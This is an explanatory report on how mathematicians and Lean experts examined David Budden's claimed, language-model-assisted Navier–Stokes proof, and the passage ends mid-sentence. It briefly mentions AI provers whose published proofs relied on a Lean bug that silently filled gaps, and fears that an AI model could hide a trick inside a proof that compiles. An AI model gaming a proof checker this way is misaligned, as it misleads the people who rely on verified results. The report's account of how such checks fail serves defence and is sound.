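# Mathematicians' rebuttal of David Budden's claimed Navier–Stokes proof

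## What does the Navier–Stokes problem ask, and how does Lean check a proof?

In December 2025 David Budden, a former engineering director at Google DeepMind, announced that he would publish a computer-checked solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, written with the help of language models. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. Budden was working in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. In January 2026 mathematicians and Lean experts examined the fragments he had released and found no proof in them. They also showed that there was a flaw in the formal statement he said he was using, which is the Lean sentence meant to express the problem. Most of the record is forum discussion and posts on X, not a published refutation.

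Their objections depend on the exact wording of the prize problem and on what it means for Lean to accept a proof.

### The equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. They date from the nineteenth century, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Equation* page gives the most basic questions about them as whether solutions exist and whether they are unique. The official wording of the prize problem comes from Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*. It has two unknowns. One is the velocity u(x, t), an arrow with components u₁, u₂ and u₃ at each point x of space and each time t ≥ 0. The other is the pressure p(x, t), a single number at each point and time. In three dimensions they must satisfy

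∂uᵢ/∂t + Σⱼ uⱼ ∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ = ν Δuᵢ − ∂p/∂xᵢ + fᵢ  (for i = 1, 2, 3)

∂u₁/∂x₁ + ∂u₂/∂x₂ + ∂u₃/∂x₃ = 0

u(x, 0) = u₀(x)

or, in vector shorthand, ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and ∇·u = 0, starting from u₀.

The first line is Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small parcel of fluid. Its left side is the parcel's acceleration, which has two parts. The term ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point. The transport term (u·∇)u is the rate at which the parcel's velocity changes because the flow carries it to a place where the velocity is different. For example, when a steady river narrows under a bridge, the velocity at each point stays constant, but a floating leaf speeds up as it enters the gap. The transport term multiplies the unknown velocity by its own derivatives, which makes the equations nonlinear and accounts for much of their difficulty.

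The right side adds up the forces. The term −∇p is the pressure force, which pushes fluid from high pressure towards low pressure. The term νΔu is internal friction. The Laplacian Δ compares the velocity at a point with the average just around it, so this term speeds up fluid that is slower than the fluid around it and slows down fluid that is faster. The viscosity ν, a positive number, sets the strength of this friction and is larger for honey than for water. The forcing f is any outside force on the fluid, such as gravity.

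The second line sets the divergence of the velocity to zero. This makes the fluid incompressible, so as much fluid enters any small box as leaves it. The pressure has no separate equation for how it changes over time and takes whatever values keep the divergence at zero. The last line sets the initial velocity u₀, which must also have zero divergence.

### What counts as a solution

Fefferman accepts a solution only if it is physically reasonable, and for a fluid that fills all of space, written ℝ³, he spells this out in two conditions. First, u and p must be smooth on ℝ³ × [0, ∞). Derivatives of every order, in space and in time, must exist at every point and at every time from zero onwards, so the flow can have no jumps, kinks or infinite speeds. Second, the energy must stay bounded:

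∫ |u(x, t)|² dx < C for all t ≥ 0.

The integral is proportional to the kinetic energy of the whole fluid at time t, and it must never exceed a fixed number C.

The energy condition excludes solutions that make no physical sense. For example, without it, a fluid at rest with no outside force could start moving at a velocity g(t) that is the same everywhere, with pressure p = −g′(t)·x, which decreases without limit in the direction of acceleration. These functions satisfy the equations exactly, even though nothing has pushed the fluid. Bounded energy excludes them because a uniform flow through infinite space has infinite energy.

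The starting flow u₀ must also be smooth, and it and all its derivatives must decay at large distances faster than any inverse power of the distance. In symbols, for every derivative ∂^α and every K there is a constant C such that |∂^α u₀(x)| ≤ C(1 + |x|)^(−K). The forcing must decay in the same way in both space and time.

Fefferman also allows a version in which the flow repeats itself with period 1 in each direction, so we only need to follow the fluid in a single unit cube whose opposite faces are joined, written ℝ³/ℤ³. The starting flow and the forcing are smooth and periodic, the forcing dies away in time, and the solution has to be smooth and periodic. These conditions again allow the sliding fluid, since a uniform wind is periodic and has finite energy in a cube. An erratum at the end of the official text rules it out by requiring the pressure to be periodic too.

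### The four alternatives

The Clay Institute asks for a proof of any one of four statements. All of them concern three dimensions and positive viscosity.

- Alternative A, existence and smoothness on ℝ³: with f = 0, for every smooth, divergence-free u₀ that dies away as above, there exist smooth u and p on ℝ³ × [0, ∞) that solve the equations with bounded energy.
- Alternative B, existence and smoothness on ℝ³/ℤ³: with f = 0, for every smooth, divergence-free, periodic u₀, there exist smooth, periodic u and p that solve the equations for all t ≥ 0.
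- Alternative C, breakdown on ℝ³: there exist a smooth, divergence-free u₀ and a smooth f, both dying away as above, for which no smooth u and p with bounded energy solve the equations on ℝ³ × [0, ∞).
- Alternative D, breakdown on ℝ³/ℤ³: there exist a smooth, divergence-free, periodic u₀ and a smooth, periodic f that dies away in time, for which no smooth, periodic u and p solve the equations for all t ≥ 0.

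In logic, ∀ means "for all", ∃ means "there exists" and ¬ means "not". A has the form ∀u₀ ∃(u, p), with f = 0, and C has the form ∃(u₀, f) ¬∃(u, p).

A and B assert global regularity, meaning that a smooth starting flow stays smooth forever. The unproven part is "forever", because mathematicians have long known that a smooth solution exists for at least a short time, whose length depends on u₀. If the longest such time T is finite, it is called the blowup time, and Fefferman notes that the velocity then becomes unbounded as t approaches T. C and D assert that such a blowup occurs for some choice of data.

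At least one of A and C must be true. If A is false, some starting flow breaks down with no outside force, and C follows by taking f = 0. Both may be true, because C allows forcing and A does not, so a breakdown that needs an outside force proves C but leaves A undecided. The same holds for B and D.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) applies the standard evaluation to a resolution of Navier–Stokes "in either direction". The solution must first appear in a refereed outlet, then at least two years must pass, and the mathematical community must have generally accepted it. The rules exclude a paper that does not address the specific questions in the official description, however closely related its subject.

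All four alternatives were still open when Budden made his announcement, and Fefferman had written that a solution would probably need "some deep, new ideas". On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof of breakdown found by an internal AI system, along with a Lean version. The flow in OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, starts from rest, so it needs forcing to move.

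### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians normally write a proof as an argument for other mathematicians, and referees read it and look for gaps. A proof in Lean is a file of code, and a program does the checking. Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, with the aim, according to Lean's own history, of joining the trust that a small logical core provides to the convenience of automated tools. Here is a complete Lean theorem:

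```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    balance - withdrawal ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The word after "theorem" is a name the author chooses freely. The brackets introduce two numbers, "balance" and "withdrawal", both of type Nat, the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The statement, that the balance minus the withdrawal is at least zero, is between the second colon and the sign :=. Everything after := is the proof. It uses Nat.zero_le, a fact already in Lean that zero is less than or equal to every natural number. The underscore stands for the number in question, which Lean works out itself.

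A harder theorem might need thousands of lines after the := sign, and authors usually write them as instructions ("simplify this", "split into two cases") which Lean carries out. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the result is a proof object, the entire argument written out in Lean's underlying logic, which Lean passes to a small program called the kernel. The kernel accepts the object only if every step follows the rules. Readers therefore don't need to trust the instructions, even if they contain bugs or a language model wrote them, because the kernel should reject any wrong step. Other people can also export the proof object and run it through an independently written checker.

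The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. In a release note of 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) reported and fixed a kernel bug that could let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even a false one. Such bugs matter for proofs designed to deceive. The objections to Budden's files did not involve bugs of this kind and concerned much simpler problems.

Even stating the Navier–Stokes problem requires exact definitions of three-dimensional space, derivatives, integrals and the Laplacian. Most Lean projects take these from mathlib, a shared library maintained by volunteers that has nearly two million lines, according to Lean. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems from 588 contributors. An author who imports mathlib can use any of those theorems as a step in a proof, as the example above uses Nat.zero_le.

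A file compiles if it passes through Lean without errors. A file that does not compile proves nothing, however correct its mathematics looks, because the kernel has not accepted the theorem. Rute (2025) remarked in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a thread he opened on the Lean community's forum that December, that proofs by cranks and AI models often fail at this first step.

A file can compile without proving its theorem, because Lean has legitimate ways of leaving things out. The most common is the word "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. If "sorry" replaces "Nat.zero_le _" in the example, the file still compiles, with a warning. Mathematicians often use it to outline a long argument before they fill in the details. But "sorry" can stand in for the proof of anything, including a false statement, so a theorem that relies on one anywhere remains unproved. The warning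 is easy to miss if the "sorry" is in another file on which the theorem depends, and Lean has occasionally given no warning. In the thread that Rute opened, Niels Voss recalled that some published proofs by an AI prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek were found in 2025 to rely on a bug in an old version of Lean that filled a gap with "sorry" without a warning.

An axiom is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, and a user can add more in a single line. Lean's *Axioms* chapter shows the danger with a two-line file that adds an axiom asserting a false statement and then derives 2 = 5 from it. Lean accepts the file because 2 = 5 does follow from the assumption. Even a plausible axiom can undermine a proof, since an author could declare the hardest step of the Navier–Stokes problem, or alternative A itself, as an axiom and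 then "prove" A from it. Rute could imagine allowing an axiom that stood for an important earlier result too hard to put into Lean, but he thought each added axiom made a proof twice as hard to trust. The command "#print axioms", followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem rests on, directly or indirectly. Any "sorry" appears in the list as sorryAx.

Some claims reduce to a long calculation, such as that the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. The kernel can do such calculations itself, but it is slow on large ones. With the command native_decide, Lean instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and records the result as an axiom. A reader then has to trust the compiler and the other software used to produce and run the code, which is much more software than the kernel. That can be reasonable for a big finite computation, but Lean's reference manual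 warns that it can yield invalid proofs wherever the compiled code and the kernel would give different answers. Since version 4.29, each use has had its own entry in the list of axioms; earlier versions recorded them all under one general label.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The theorem about bank balances compiles, contains no "sorry" and adds no axiom. But read as English, it means that nobody can overdraw an account, which is false.

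The problem is the use of Nat, Lean's type for the natural numbers, which include nothing below zero. Lean has to return a natural number for every subtraction in Nat, so by convention it returns zero when the true answer would be negative. With a balance of 5 and a withdrawal of 7, the statement is therefore about 0, not −2, and the theorem is trivially true. Replacing Nat with Int, Lean's type for the integers, gives the intended statement, which is false, so no genuine proof of it will compile.

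In both cases, Lean's kernel correctly certified that the proof establishes the statement as written. It does not check whether the statement matches what the author meant, and the name "never_overdrawn" has no effect on the check. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* guide warns that it is very easy to write down something complicated, name it TheRiemannHypothesis, and prove it, even though it does not state the Riemann hypothesis at all. The guide also describes a more basic mistake, which is to confuse stating a result with proving it. A Lean file that defines and names the statement 2 + 2 = 5 will compile, because defining a statement does not assert that it is true.

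Lean users call a formal statement that misses its intended meaning a misformalization. The Navier–Stokes problem is much easier to misformalize than a bank balance, because each condition in Fefferman's text, from the decay of u₀ to the periodic pressure, needs its own line of code, and the definitions rely throughout on conventions like the one for subtraction. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, which puts alternatives A to D into Lean, points out one such convention. Where a velocity field has no derivative, Lean sets the derivative to zero, so a field too rough to have a divergence counts as incompressible at that point. This is harmless in DeepMind's file, which separately requires the velocity to be smooth, but omitting that requirement would change the problem without producing an error message. The statement Budden said he was using came from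 a different collection, LeanDojo's, and did have a flaw.

In Rute's thread, Elliot Glazer argued that each famous open problem should have a standard file, so that anyone could paste a claimed solution into an online editor and immediately see where it failed. The failures he had in mind correspond to three questions a reader can ask about any claimed Lean proof.

1. Does it compile? The Lean community asks for a complete project and not a loose file, because Lean and mathlib change so often that code which runs on one machine may fail on another. The build must also include the file that contains the main theorem.
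2. What does it assume? The output of "#print axioms" should contain nothing beyond the three standard axioms.
3. Does it state the right problem? Here a person has to compare the Lean statement, and every definition it depends on, with the official text. For a theorem that mathlib does not already state, the Lean community wants an expert to confirm the match.

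## What did Budden claim, and how did mathematicians respond?

Over about two weeks in December 2025 and January 2026, Budden publicly promised a complete Lean proof, bet $10,000 on it, and released two Lean files and at least one screenshot. There is no record of the complete proof. On 2 January, Freeman (2026), in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, asked on the Lean community's forum where he could find the discussion of the claim. There wasn't one, so the discussion took place in the replies to his question. Several of the experts who replied had already made up their minds about the mathematics, and much of the thread was about whether Budden deserved an answer at all.

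### Budden's background and his claim

Budden's published work is in machine learning. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *David Budden*, lists his papers from 2018 to 2024. He was one of many co-authors on the 2019 paper about AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II, and on the 2021 report about Gopher, a DeepMind language model. Other papers cover robotics, speech synthesis and more efficient designs for language models. None of the listed papers is about fluid equations. The bibliography could be missing a pure mathematics paper, but nobody in the forum thread mentioned one. Business News' short profile *David Budden* describes an AI researcher, very likely the same man, who has a PhD in computer vision and artificial intelligence, did postdoctoral work at MIT and was a world robot soccer champion in 2014.

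By December 2025 Budden had left DeepMind and was running a start-up, possibly called Pingu. *Preventing LLM-Induced Psychosis at Work*, a machine-made transcript of a Learning Library video, gives that name and calls him the founder and chief executive, but it spells his surname several different ways, so the company's name may also be wrong.

Budden's claim got some extra credence at first because he was a former director at Google DeepMind. The company had published research on singularities in fluid equations in September 2025, and Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, recalled in Freeman's thread that people knew DeepMind was thinking about Navier–Stokes. Eric Wieser, who helps to maintain mathlib, pointed out that Budden was not an author of DeepMind's paper.

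Budden probably claimed to have proved global regularity, which would be alternative A or B, but the only evidence for this is one sentence from a bystander. Freeman described the result as a proof that the equation is "well behaved", but he was new to the forum and was paraphrasing. In the text of his bet, Budden promised a solution to the "Navier-Stokes Smoothness and Existence problem", which is just the problem's name. The LeanDojo statement he said he was using doesn't show which answer he meant either, because it joins existence and breakdown with an "or".

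Language models did much of the writing. According to Learning Library, Budden posted equations from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and shared some of his prompts. Mirek Olšák, a forum member who examined the Lean files closely, thought the first one had so many errors that probably nobody had tried to run Lean on it. He imagined that someone had asked ChatGPT or Gemini to translate a mathematical document into Lean. Nobody established how much of the underlying mathematics was Budden's own.

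The speaker in the video presents Budden as the most prominent recent example of "LLM-induced psychosis", but acknowledges that this is not yet a recognised psychiatric disorder. The speaker's reasons are that Budden asked the model to check his work in a way that invited agreement, and that mathematicians who looked at his Lean code found it unconvincing. Neither is medical evidence. Nobody in the forum thread used the phrase. Olšák reported a "common belief" that Budden was making bold claims to draw attention to his start-up, but offered no evidence of this motive.

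### The $10,000 bet

*Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* (2025), a page on the prediction site Manifold, lists Marcus Hutter and Isaac King as the other parties to the bet. Hutter is an AI theorist at DeepMind who knew Budden's work well; dblp lists three conference papers they wrote together in 2020 and 2021. The Manifold page doesn't give King's share, so he may have put up some of the $10,000 or made a separate wager.

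The mathematician Timothy Chow quoted the bet's central clause in Freeman's thread. Budden bet that he would "upload a paper to arXiv.org during the calendar year 2025" that solved the problem. (Mathematicians use arXiv to post papers before peer review.) According to Olšák, the Clay Mathematics Institute must also recognise that paper as a solution.

Under these terms, Budden would lose the bet at midnight on 31 December 2025 if he had uploaded nothing. Even a correct proof uploaded that day could hardly have won him the bet before 2028, because of the Clay Institute's two-year wait.

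Chow saw a possible dispute over the word "upload". The site's moderators had held some of his own papers for weeks, and he had heard of them rejecting reasonable ones, so a paper Budden submitted on time might never appear. Olšák thought a submission would be enough, since Budden could publish the same proof elsewhere and the Clay Institute could still recognise it. Chow replied that the bet did not use the word "submit", and that a paper missing from the site had arguably not been uploaded to it. On the morning of 3 January, Buzzard called the discussion off-topic because the paper did not exist.

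Under the terms Chow quoted, Budden lost the bet at the end of 2025 unless he had uploaded a paper that nobody in the thread had seen. There is no known record of the outcome, including whether he conceded or paid.

### What he released, and when

According to Learning Library, Budden made his first release on the weekend of 20 December, publishing equations and what he called a Lean proof. The transcript gives "December first" as the date by which he promised a full proof, but that date had already passed. The speaker almost certainly said the 31st, which was also the deadline for the bet.

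On 3 January Jason Rute, who had opened the forum's earlier discussion of standards for Lean proofs, went through everything Budden was known to have shared. With the other comments in Freeman's thread, his account gives this list:

- A first public file, which did not compile. Buzzard placed it on the first day of the affair, so it probably dates from the weekend of 20 December.
- A file that Budden sent privately to Elliot Glazer, and mentioned on X. Nobody gave its date.
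- A second public file, which did compile and was out by 2 January. Olšák wrote that even Budden called its contents basic results, and Rute judged it "quite incomplete".
- A screenshot of the many errors that Budden was still trying to fix. On 3 January this was the last that Rute had heard from him.

One of the public files was probably ns-lite.lean. In the comments on the market *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*, Glazer wrote that everyone agreed this file was invalid. The market's creator replied with a ruling dated 23 December, so the file must have been public by then.

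Rute saw "a fairly simple story" in this sequence: Budden's early files assumed much of what they were meant to prove and failed to compile, and he then learned to use Lean properly and produced a working file that was nowhere near a proof. Some forum members worried that Budden had a finished proof built on a trick, but Rute doubted that any finished proof existed. He pointed out that none of the code was very complicated and that Budden had spoken of writing it all at the last minute. He read Budden's public claims as ambitious promises to deliver a proof.

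### The experts on the forum

Buzzard said the matter "was all over on day 1", when Budden offered code that didn't compile as evidence that he was onto something. Buzzard considered everything after that noise. He is not a specialist in fluid equations, but his objection didn't require that expertise. He has spent years promoting Lean among mathematicians, and Fortune (2026) describes the language as his career project. A Lean file that doesn't compile is no stronger evidence than an ordinary manuscript, and no one in the thread could point to a manuscript Budden had published.

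Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University who also works on Lean proofs about prime numbers, refused to discuss the claim on X and ignored journalists who asked about it.

Glazer, by contrast, encouraged Budden to make his code run in Lean's web editor so that others could easily check it. Glazer trained as a set theorist and worked on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Rute credited Glazer's coaching with getting Budden from files that failed to one that compiled. Glazer had also encouraged using the LeanDojo statement as a target, although he had said on X that it needed more scrutiny.

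On the evening of 2 January Tomas Skrivan, who had earlier written that Budden sounded "like any other crank", looked up the statement and noticed it was wrong. By the early hours of 3 January Olšák had posted a Lean file that "solved" the problem by using the statement's mistakes to disprove it. He did it mostly for fun, and wrote that if Budden could brag about a Lean solution, the forum could do the same but better.

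### Budden's complaints about Lean

Budden's side appears on the forum only in other people's accounts of his posts. On 5 January Wieser quoted one in which Budden swore at Lean, said that he was still trying to finish, and complained that he was "fighting an uphill battle with mathlib, not with LLMs" (mathlib is Lean's mathematics library). Wieser thought Lean had made it too hard for Budden to get away with nonsense.

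Olšák took the complaint more seriously. He agreed that Lean is far less convenient for differential equations than computer algebra systems, the programs that mathematicians and engineers use to manipulate formulas. Routine steps can take effort in Lean. But he would expect a system able to solve a Millennium problem to manage the Lean work too. This reply is strong if the same AI system both found the proof and wrote the code, but weaker against someone who has a sound argument on paper and little experience of Lean, as many mathematicians do. Budden could have answered Olšák by publishing such an argument.

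He also complained that code which worked on his own computer failed in the web editor, even though both ran a version of Lean 4. Wieser could think of two explanations. Budden might have had the same version of Lean in both places but a newer copy of mathlib in one, or he might have had two different releases of Lean 4 and assumed they were compatible because both version numbers began with a 4. Many software projects follow that convention, but as far as Wieser knew, Lean does not claim to. The error messages were evidence for the second explanation, because they came from a change that mathlib had made more than one release earlier to WithLp, the part of the library that determines how lengths are measured in spaces such as ℝ³.

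So the incompatibility was probably real, but a complete project would have dealt with it by recording which versions of Lean and mathlib the code needed. Rute wrote that Budden had never been open about how he had installed Lean, which version he had, or whether he used Lake, the tool that manages such projects. Rute added that publishing full projects instead of single files "would have helped a lot", and doubted that anyone would now volunteer to fix the problem, given Budden's behavior.

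Wieser suggested that the Lean editor could show users which copy of mathlib they were importing. Marc Huisinga, who works on Lean's editor tools, replied on 12 January that he would prefer a separate command for this, and that neither would have prevented "the Budden situation". The thread ends there without a finished file from Budden.

### Whether to answer at all

Kontorovich asked the forum whether his silence was a mistake, and said he was hoping the affair would go away without his having to waste time on it. There is a good case for staying silent. Until Budden produced a proof, there was only a promise to refute, and Wieser had said that morning that he saw little for the forum to discuss without the promised file. Replies also give a claim more attention. When Skrivan suggested posting the flaw in the LeanDojo statement on the prediction market, Olšák preferred to report it to the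 statement's maintainers, because he doubted that anyone could contribute anything meaningful to "Budden's show".

Eric Vergo, another forum member, answered that some problems do go away when people ignore them, but the ones that don't "tend to hit pretty hard". A journalist had contacted Buzzard that same day, to his dismay. If every expert ignores a reporter, the reporter can interview only the claimant and whoever else is willing to talk. Freeman had already met a smaller version of this problem when he searched the forum before posting and found nothing, despite repeated answers from Google's Gemini that the discussion was there somewhere.

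Artie Khovanov proposed a compromise: respected members of the community would speak to journalists off the record and bluntly assess such claims. This would give the press an expert view without requiring academics to break professional norms, which Khovanov thought were badly suited to the modern media. Nobody in the thread took up the idea. Its weakness is that readers cannot judge an expert whose name they don't know, and a private briefing leaves no public record for people who look into the claim later.

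Experts had spoken openly about a similar case a few months earlier. In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI claimed or suggested that GPT-5 had solved open mathematical problems. The Decoder reported that the model had only found existing results that were unfamiliar to Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website about the problems. Bloom called the announcement misleading, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Bloom could say exactly what was wrong with the claim because the results were already in print. The forum could not do the same in December, because Budden was promising a proof that nobody could yet inspect.

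Chow proposed offering Budden a $1 million bet that he was wrong. Chow admitted that this might be ethically questionable, but he saw two benefits. The result could be checked in Lean, so an independent third party should be able to settle the bet. It would also push the Lean community to apply its ideas about how to judge claimed proofs of famous problems, and the winnings could pay for that work. By 3 January Chow thought he could probably find someone to put up the money against Budden, perhaps with the Clay Institute as referee, but he was less and less confident that Budden had $1 million to lose.

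The bet was open to an ethical objection, since it would have taken a very large sum from someone its backers were sure was mistaken. There was also a practical objection. Less than three hours after Chow made his suggestion at 21:50 on 2 January, Olšák posted his joke solution, which disproved the LeanDojo statement without any fluid mechanics. If the parties had agreed that Budden could win only by proving that statement in Lean, he would have lost even with a correct solution of the real problem. Lean could have settled such a bet only after experts had agreed on a correct statement.

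The forum's members mostly checked the files in public, and they had some practice at this. In July 2025 Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, asked the same forum about an alleged Lean proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for whole numbers. Five minutes later Michael Rothgang replied that the project's description looked like the work of a language model and that 140 lines was far too short to be believable. He then tried to run the code. Such checks are quick when a file fails in an obvious way. People had dealt with Budden's first file just as quickly, mostly on X, and Vergo thought the community had handled it well. He said its attitude was to ask for the files and that it saw nothing to discuss until they arrived.

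Skrivan worried that Budden might post a large, impressive-looking proof that compiled but in which an AI model had hidden a trick, and that this could damage Lean's reputation. Buzzard didn't think it would, since plenty of Lean projects already purport to prove nonsense. Rute was confident that experts would quickly find either interesting mathematics or a trivial error in any claimed solution of a Millennium problem. He worried more about minor theorems, which nobody would examine as carefully.

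Vergo expected that even with good checking tools, the community would face more claims than it could handle. He also thought that mistakes now mattered more than they used to, because AI companies were using Lean to test and train their models. His argument implies that public checking can go only so far, because five minutes of an expert's time per file adds up over thousands of files. It also supports Rute's request for complete projects, which would let a computer do most of the rebuilding and testing.

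Public checking worked best for a single famous claim. Kontorovich saved time by staying silent, but anyone who searched for an expert opinion found nothing. The members who opened the files could name specific errors that other people could confirm. By the evening of 3 January, Olšák had reported the flaws in the LeanDojo statement to its maintainers, and Skrivan had submitted a new version of the problem to Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems stated in Lean.

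## What was wrong with the Lean files he released?

According to Rute's summary in Freeman's thread, Budden's early files didn't compile, a later one did, and a screenshot of errors followed. The people who read the files quoted only one line of code, so short descriptions are the only source for most of the known faults.

The file ns-lite.lean is most likely the first public one, because it was out by 23 December, two or three days after Budden's first release. In an exchange about the command native_decide in the comments on *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*, Elliot Glazer cited it as an example of a file that readers dismiss as soon as they find an added axiom. Rute later recalled that Budden's first code used native_decide. But neither of them said that this code was ns-lite.lean, and Lean can only give a reliable list of axioms for a theorem it has accepted,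 which would fit the later file better.

### Assuming the conclusion

Rute described the early files as "very circular in their logic with lots of axioms and assumptions". He gave no examples, but a toy file shows how this can happen:

```
def speed (t : Nat) : Nat := 2 ^ t

axiom energy_estimate : ∃ C : Nat, ∀ t, speed t ≤ C

theorem never_blows_up : ∃ C : Nat, ∀ t, speed t ≤ C :=
  energy_estimate
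```

The first line defines a speed that doubles every second (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). The theorem states that the speed never exceeds some fixed number C. This is false, because repeated doubling eventually exceeds any number. The file compiles anyway, because the axiom makes Lean accept this same claim without proof. The name "energy_estimate" makes the axiom look like a routine result, and in a long file it could be hundreds of lines away from the theorem. The command "#print axioms never_blows_up" would reveal the axiom.

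An author can also put the same claim into the theorem as a condition:

```
theorem never_blows_up (h : ∃ C : Nat, ∀ t, speed t ≤ C) :
    ∃ C : Nat, ∀ t, speed t ≤ C := h
```

This theorem is true, but it only means that if the speed is bounded, then it is bounded. It adds no axiom, so "#print axioms" doesn't reveal the problem, and a reader has to spot it in the statement itself.

Circular reasoning about the real equations can be harder to spot. A file might assume that the fluid's speed stays below some limit and conclude that the flow stays smooth forever. The reasoning could be correct, because a smooth flow can break down only if its speed grows without limit. But nobody knew how to prove that the speed stays bounded, so the file would have assumed the hardest part of the problem. Budden's early files also didn't compile, so Lean had not confirmed even the steps from his assumptions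 to his conclusions.

### Proving that exp(−2) is less than 0.14

Mirek Olšák quoted the one line of code that anyone reproduced in the thread. He wrote that it was "allegedly" in Budden's file, so he may have had it second-hand:

```
have h_exp : Real.exp (-2) < 0.14 := by native_decide
```

"have" introduces an intermediate step in a proof. The step here is that exp(−2), or e to the power −2, is less than 0.14. This is true, since exp(−2) is about 0.1353. The mistake is using native_decide to prove it, because native_decide can't settle this kind of question.

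The command needs a yes-or-no procedure to compile and run. Lean has one for comparing whole numbers, but mathlib has none for comparing real numbers, which it defines using infinite sequences of fractions that get closer and closer together.

This inequality can easily be checked by hand. The series for exp(−2) begins 1 − 2 + 2 − 4/3 + 2/3. The first eight terms sum to about 0.1302, and adding the ninth gives about 0.1365. The later terms alternate in sign and keep shrinking, so exp(−2) lies between those two sums, both of which are below 0.14.

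A program could compare two real numbers the same way, by improving its approximations until they separated. If the numbers were equal, the approximations would never separate and the program would run forever, so no program of this kind can settle every comparison.

Meiburg (2025), in *Discussion*, introduced a partial way around this, an add-on library called ComputableReal. It stores upper and lower bounds for a real number and lets native_decide prove some inequalities, such as that the square root of 2 is greater than 4/3. Its design allows comparisons that may never finish. The library also had gaps at the time. When Bolton Bailey tried it on an inequality with a fractional power, Lean returned an error because part of the expression had no executable code. Mario Carneiro and Eric Wieser wondered whether mathlib should adopt such a definition for all its real numbers. Alex Meiburg,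 who wrote the library, was sceptical, because a definition that makes theorems easy to prove is not usually the one that makes calculations fast.

Olšák allowed for this kind of exception when he wrote that native_decide could not prove the inequality "unless you refactor real numbers". Nobody reported that Budden had done so. With mathlib's ordinary real numbers, the line would have produced an error, which alone would have stopped the file from compiling.

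Ninety minutes after Olšák quoted the line, Snir Broshi posted a working three-line proof. The first line rewrites −2 as 2 × (−1), which turns exp(−2) into the square of exp(−1). The second uses a theorem already in mathlib to show that exp(−1) is less than a decimal close to it, about 0.36788, so exp(−2) is less than the square of that decimal. The last line uses arithmetic to check that this square, about 0.1353, is less than 0.14. Lean's kernel can check every step, so a reader doesn't have to trust any compiled code.

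Anyone who knew mathlib could have fixed this small mistake in three lines. But it supports Olšák's suspicion that nobody had run Lean on the first file, because Lean would have flagged the line immediately.

### How serious is native_decide?

Someone on X was alarmed that Budden's first file used native_decide at all. Rute thought this was an overreaction. He accepted that the command is "inconsistent in theory", meaning a user can exploit it to prove something false, but said it has practical uses and can work as a first step. He added that Budden's code hadn't compiled anyway.

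Glazer replied that anyone who claims to have proved a famous conjecture in Lean has a "massive onus" to meet the highest standards. He called native_decide "a yellow flag rather than a red flag", and thought it fair to criticise its use in a claim like Budden's. In December he had argued on the prediction market that native_decide should count as an added axiom. The market's creator agreed and ruled that a proof relying on it would count as incomplete.

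Lean users were already debating the native_decide command when Budden released his first file. On 21 December GasStationManager (2025), in *Automated verification of native_decide*, noted that several AI systems had started to use it in their proofs, mostly harmlessly. The mathematician Thomas Bloom asked why Lean has a command that can lead to false proofs. Kevin Buzzard replied that it is easy to cheat with it, but that someone who doesn't cheat gets fast and accurate calculations, as they would in Python. Henrik Böving said that compiled code can be faster by several orders of magnitude. Olšák wanted Lean's developers to make the command trustworthy in the long run, perhaps by proving the compiler correct, but Böving thought repairing that proof after every change would be too much of a burden. Mathlib doesn't allow native_decide.

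A bug that came to light in September 2026 supports Glazer's caution. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch the security company found in Lean's function for extracting part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. The company proved in the ordinary way that the piece was empty, and used native_decide to prove that it was not. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the company could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

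The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, which would include any Budden could have used, though nobody has suggested that he exploited it. Lean's kernel was not at fault, and "#print axioms" showed that the proof depended on native_decide. The command's output also named the specific result, because of a change that Breitner (2026) had announced in *Heads up* that February.

Rute was right about Budden's file. If the quoted line was in it, native_decide could not run there, so whether to trust its answer didn't matter. But Glazer's standard is better for a finished proof of a famous problem, and Budden could have met it with little effort. Broshi's proof shows this for one line, and GasStationManager had built an AI tool that replaces native_decide with ordinary proofs. In tests on an AI system's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the tool eventually succeeded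 every time.

### A fluid with only one dimension

Glazer pointed out on the market that people tend to stop reading once they find an added axiom, because Lean can detect one automatically, while checking a problem statement takes a lot of manual work. As far as he could tell, nobody had checked whether ns-lite.lean stated the right problem.

Another commenter then looked at a file they took to be ns-lite.lean. Its definition of a solution, NSSolution, represented the physical quantities as functions from ℝ to ℝ, which take one real number and return one real number. Velocity in the prize problem depends on four numbers, three for position and one for time, and has three components, one for each direction of motion. When Tomas Skrivan wrote his own version in Freeman's thread, he gave velocity the type ℝ³ → ℝ → ℝ³, which takes a point in space and then a time, and returns a three-dimensional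 vector.

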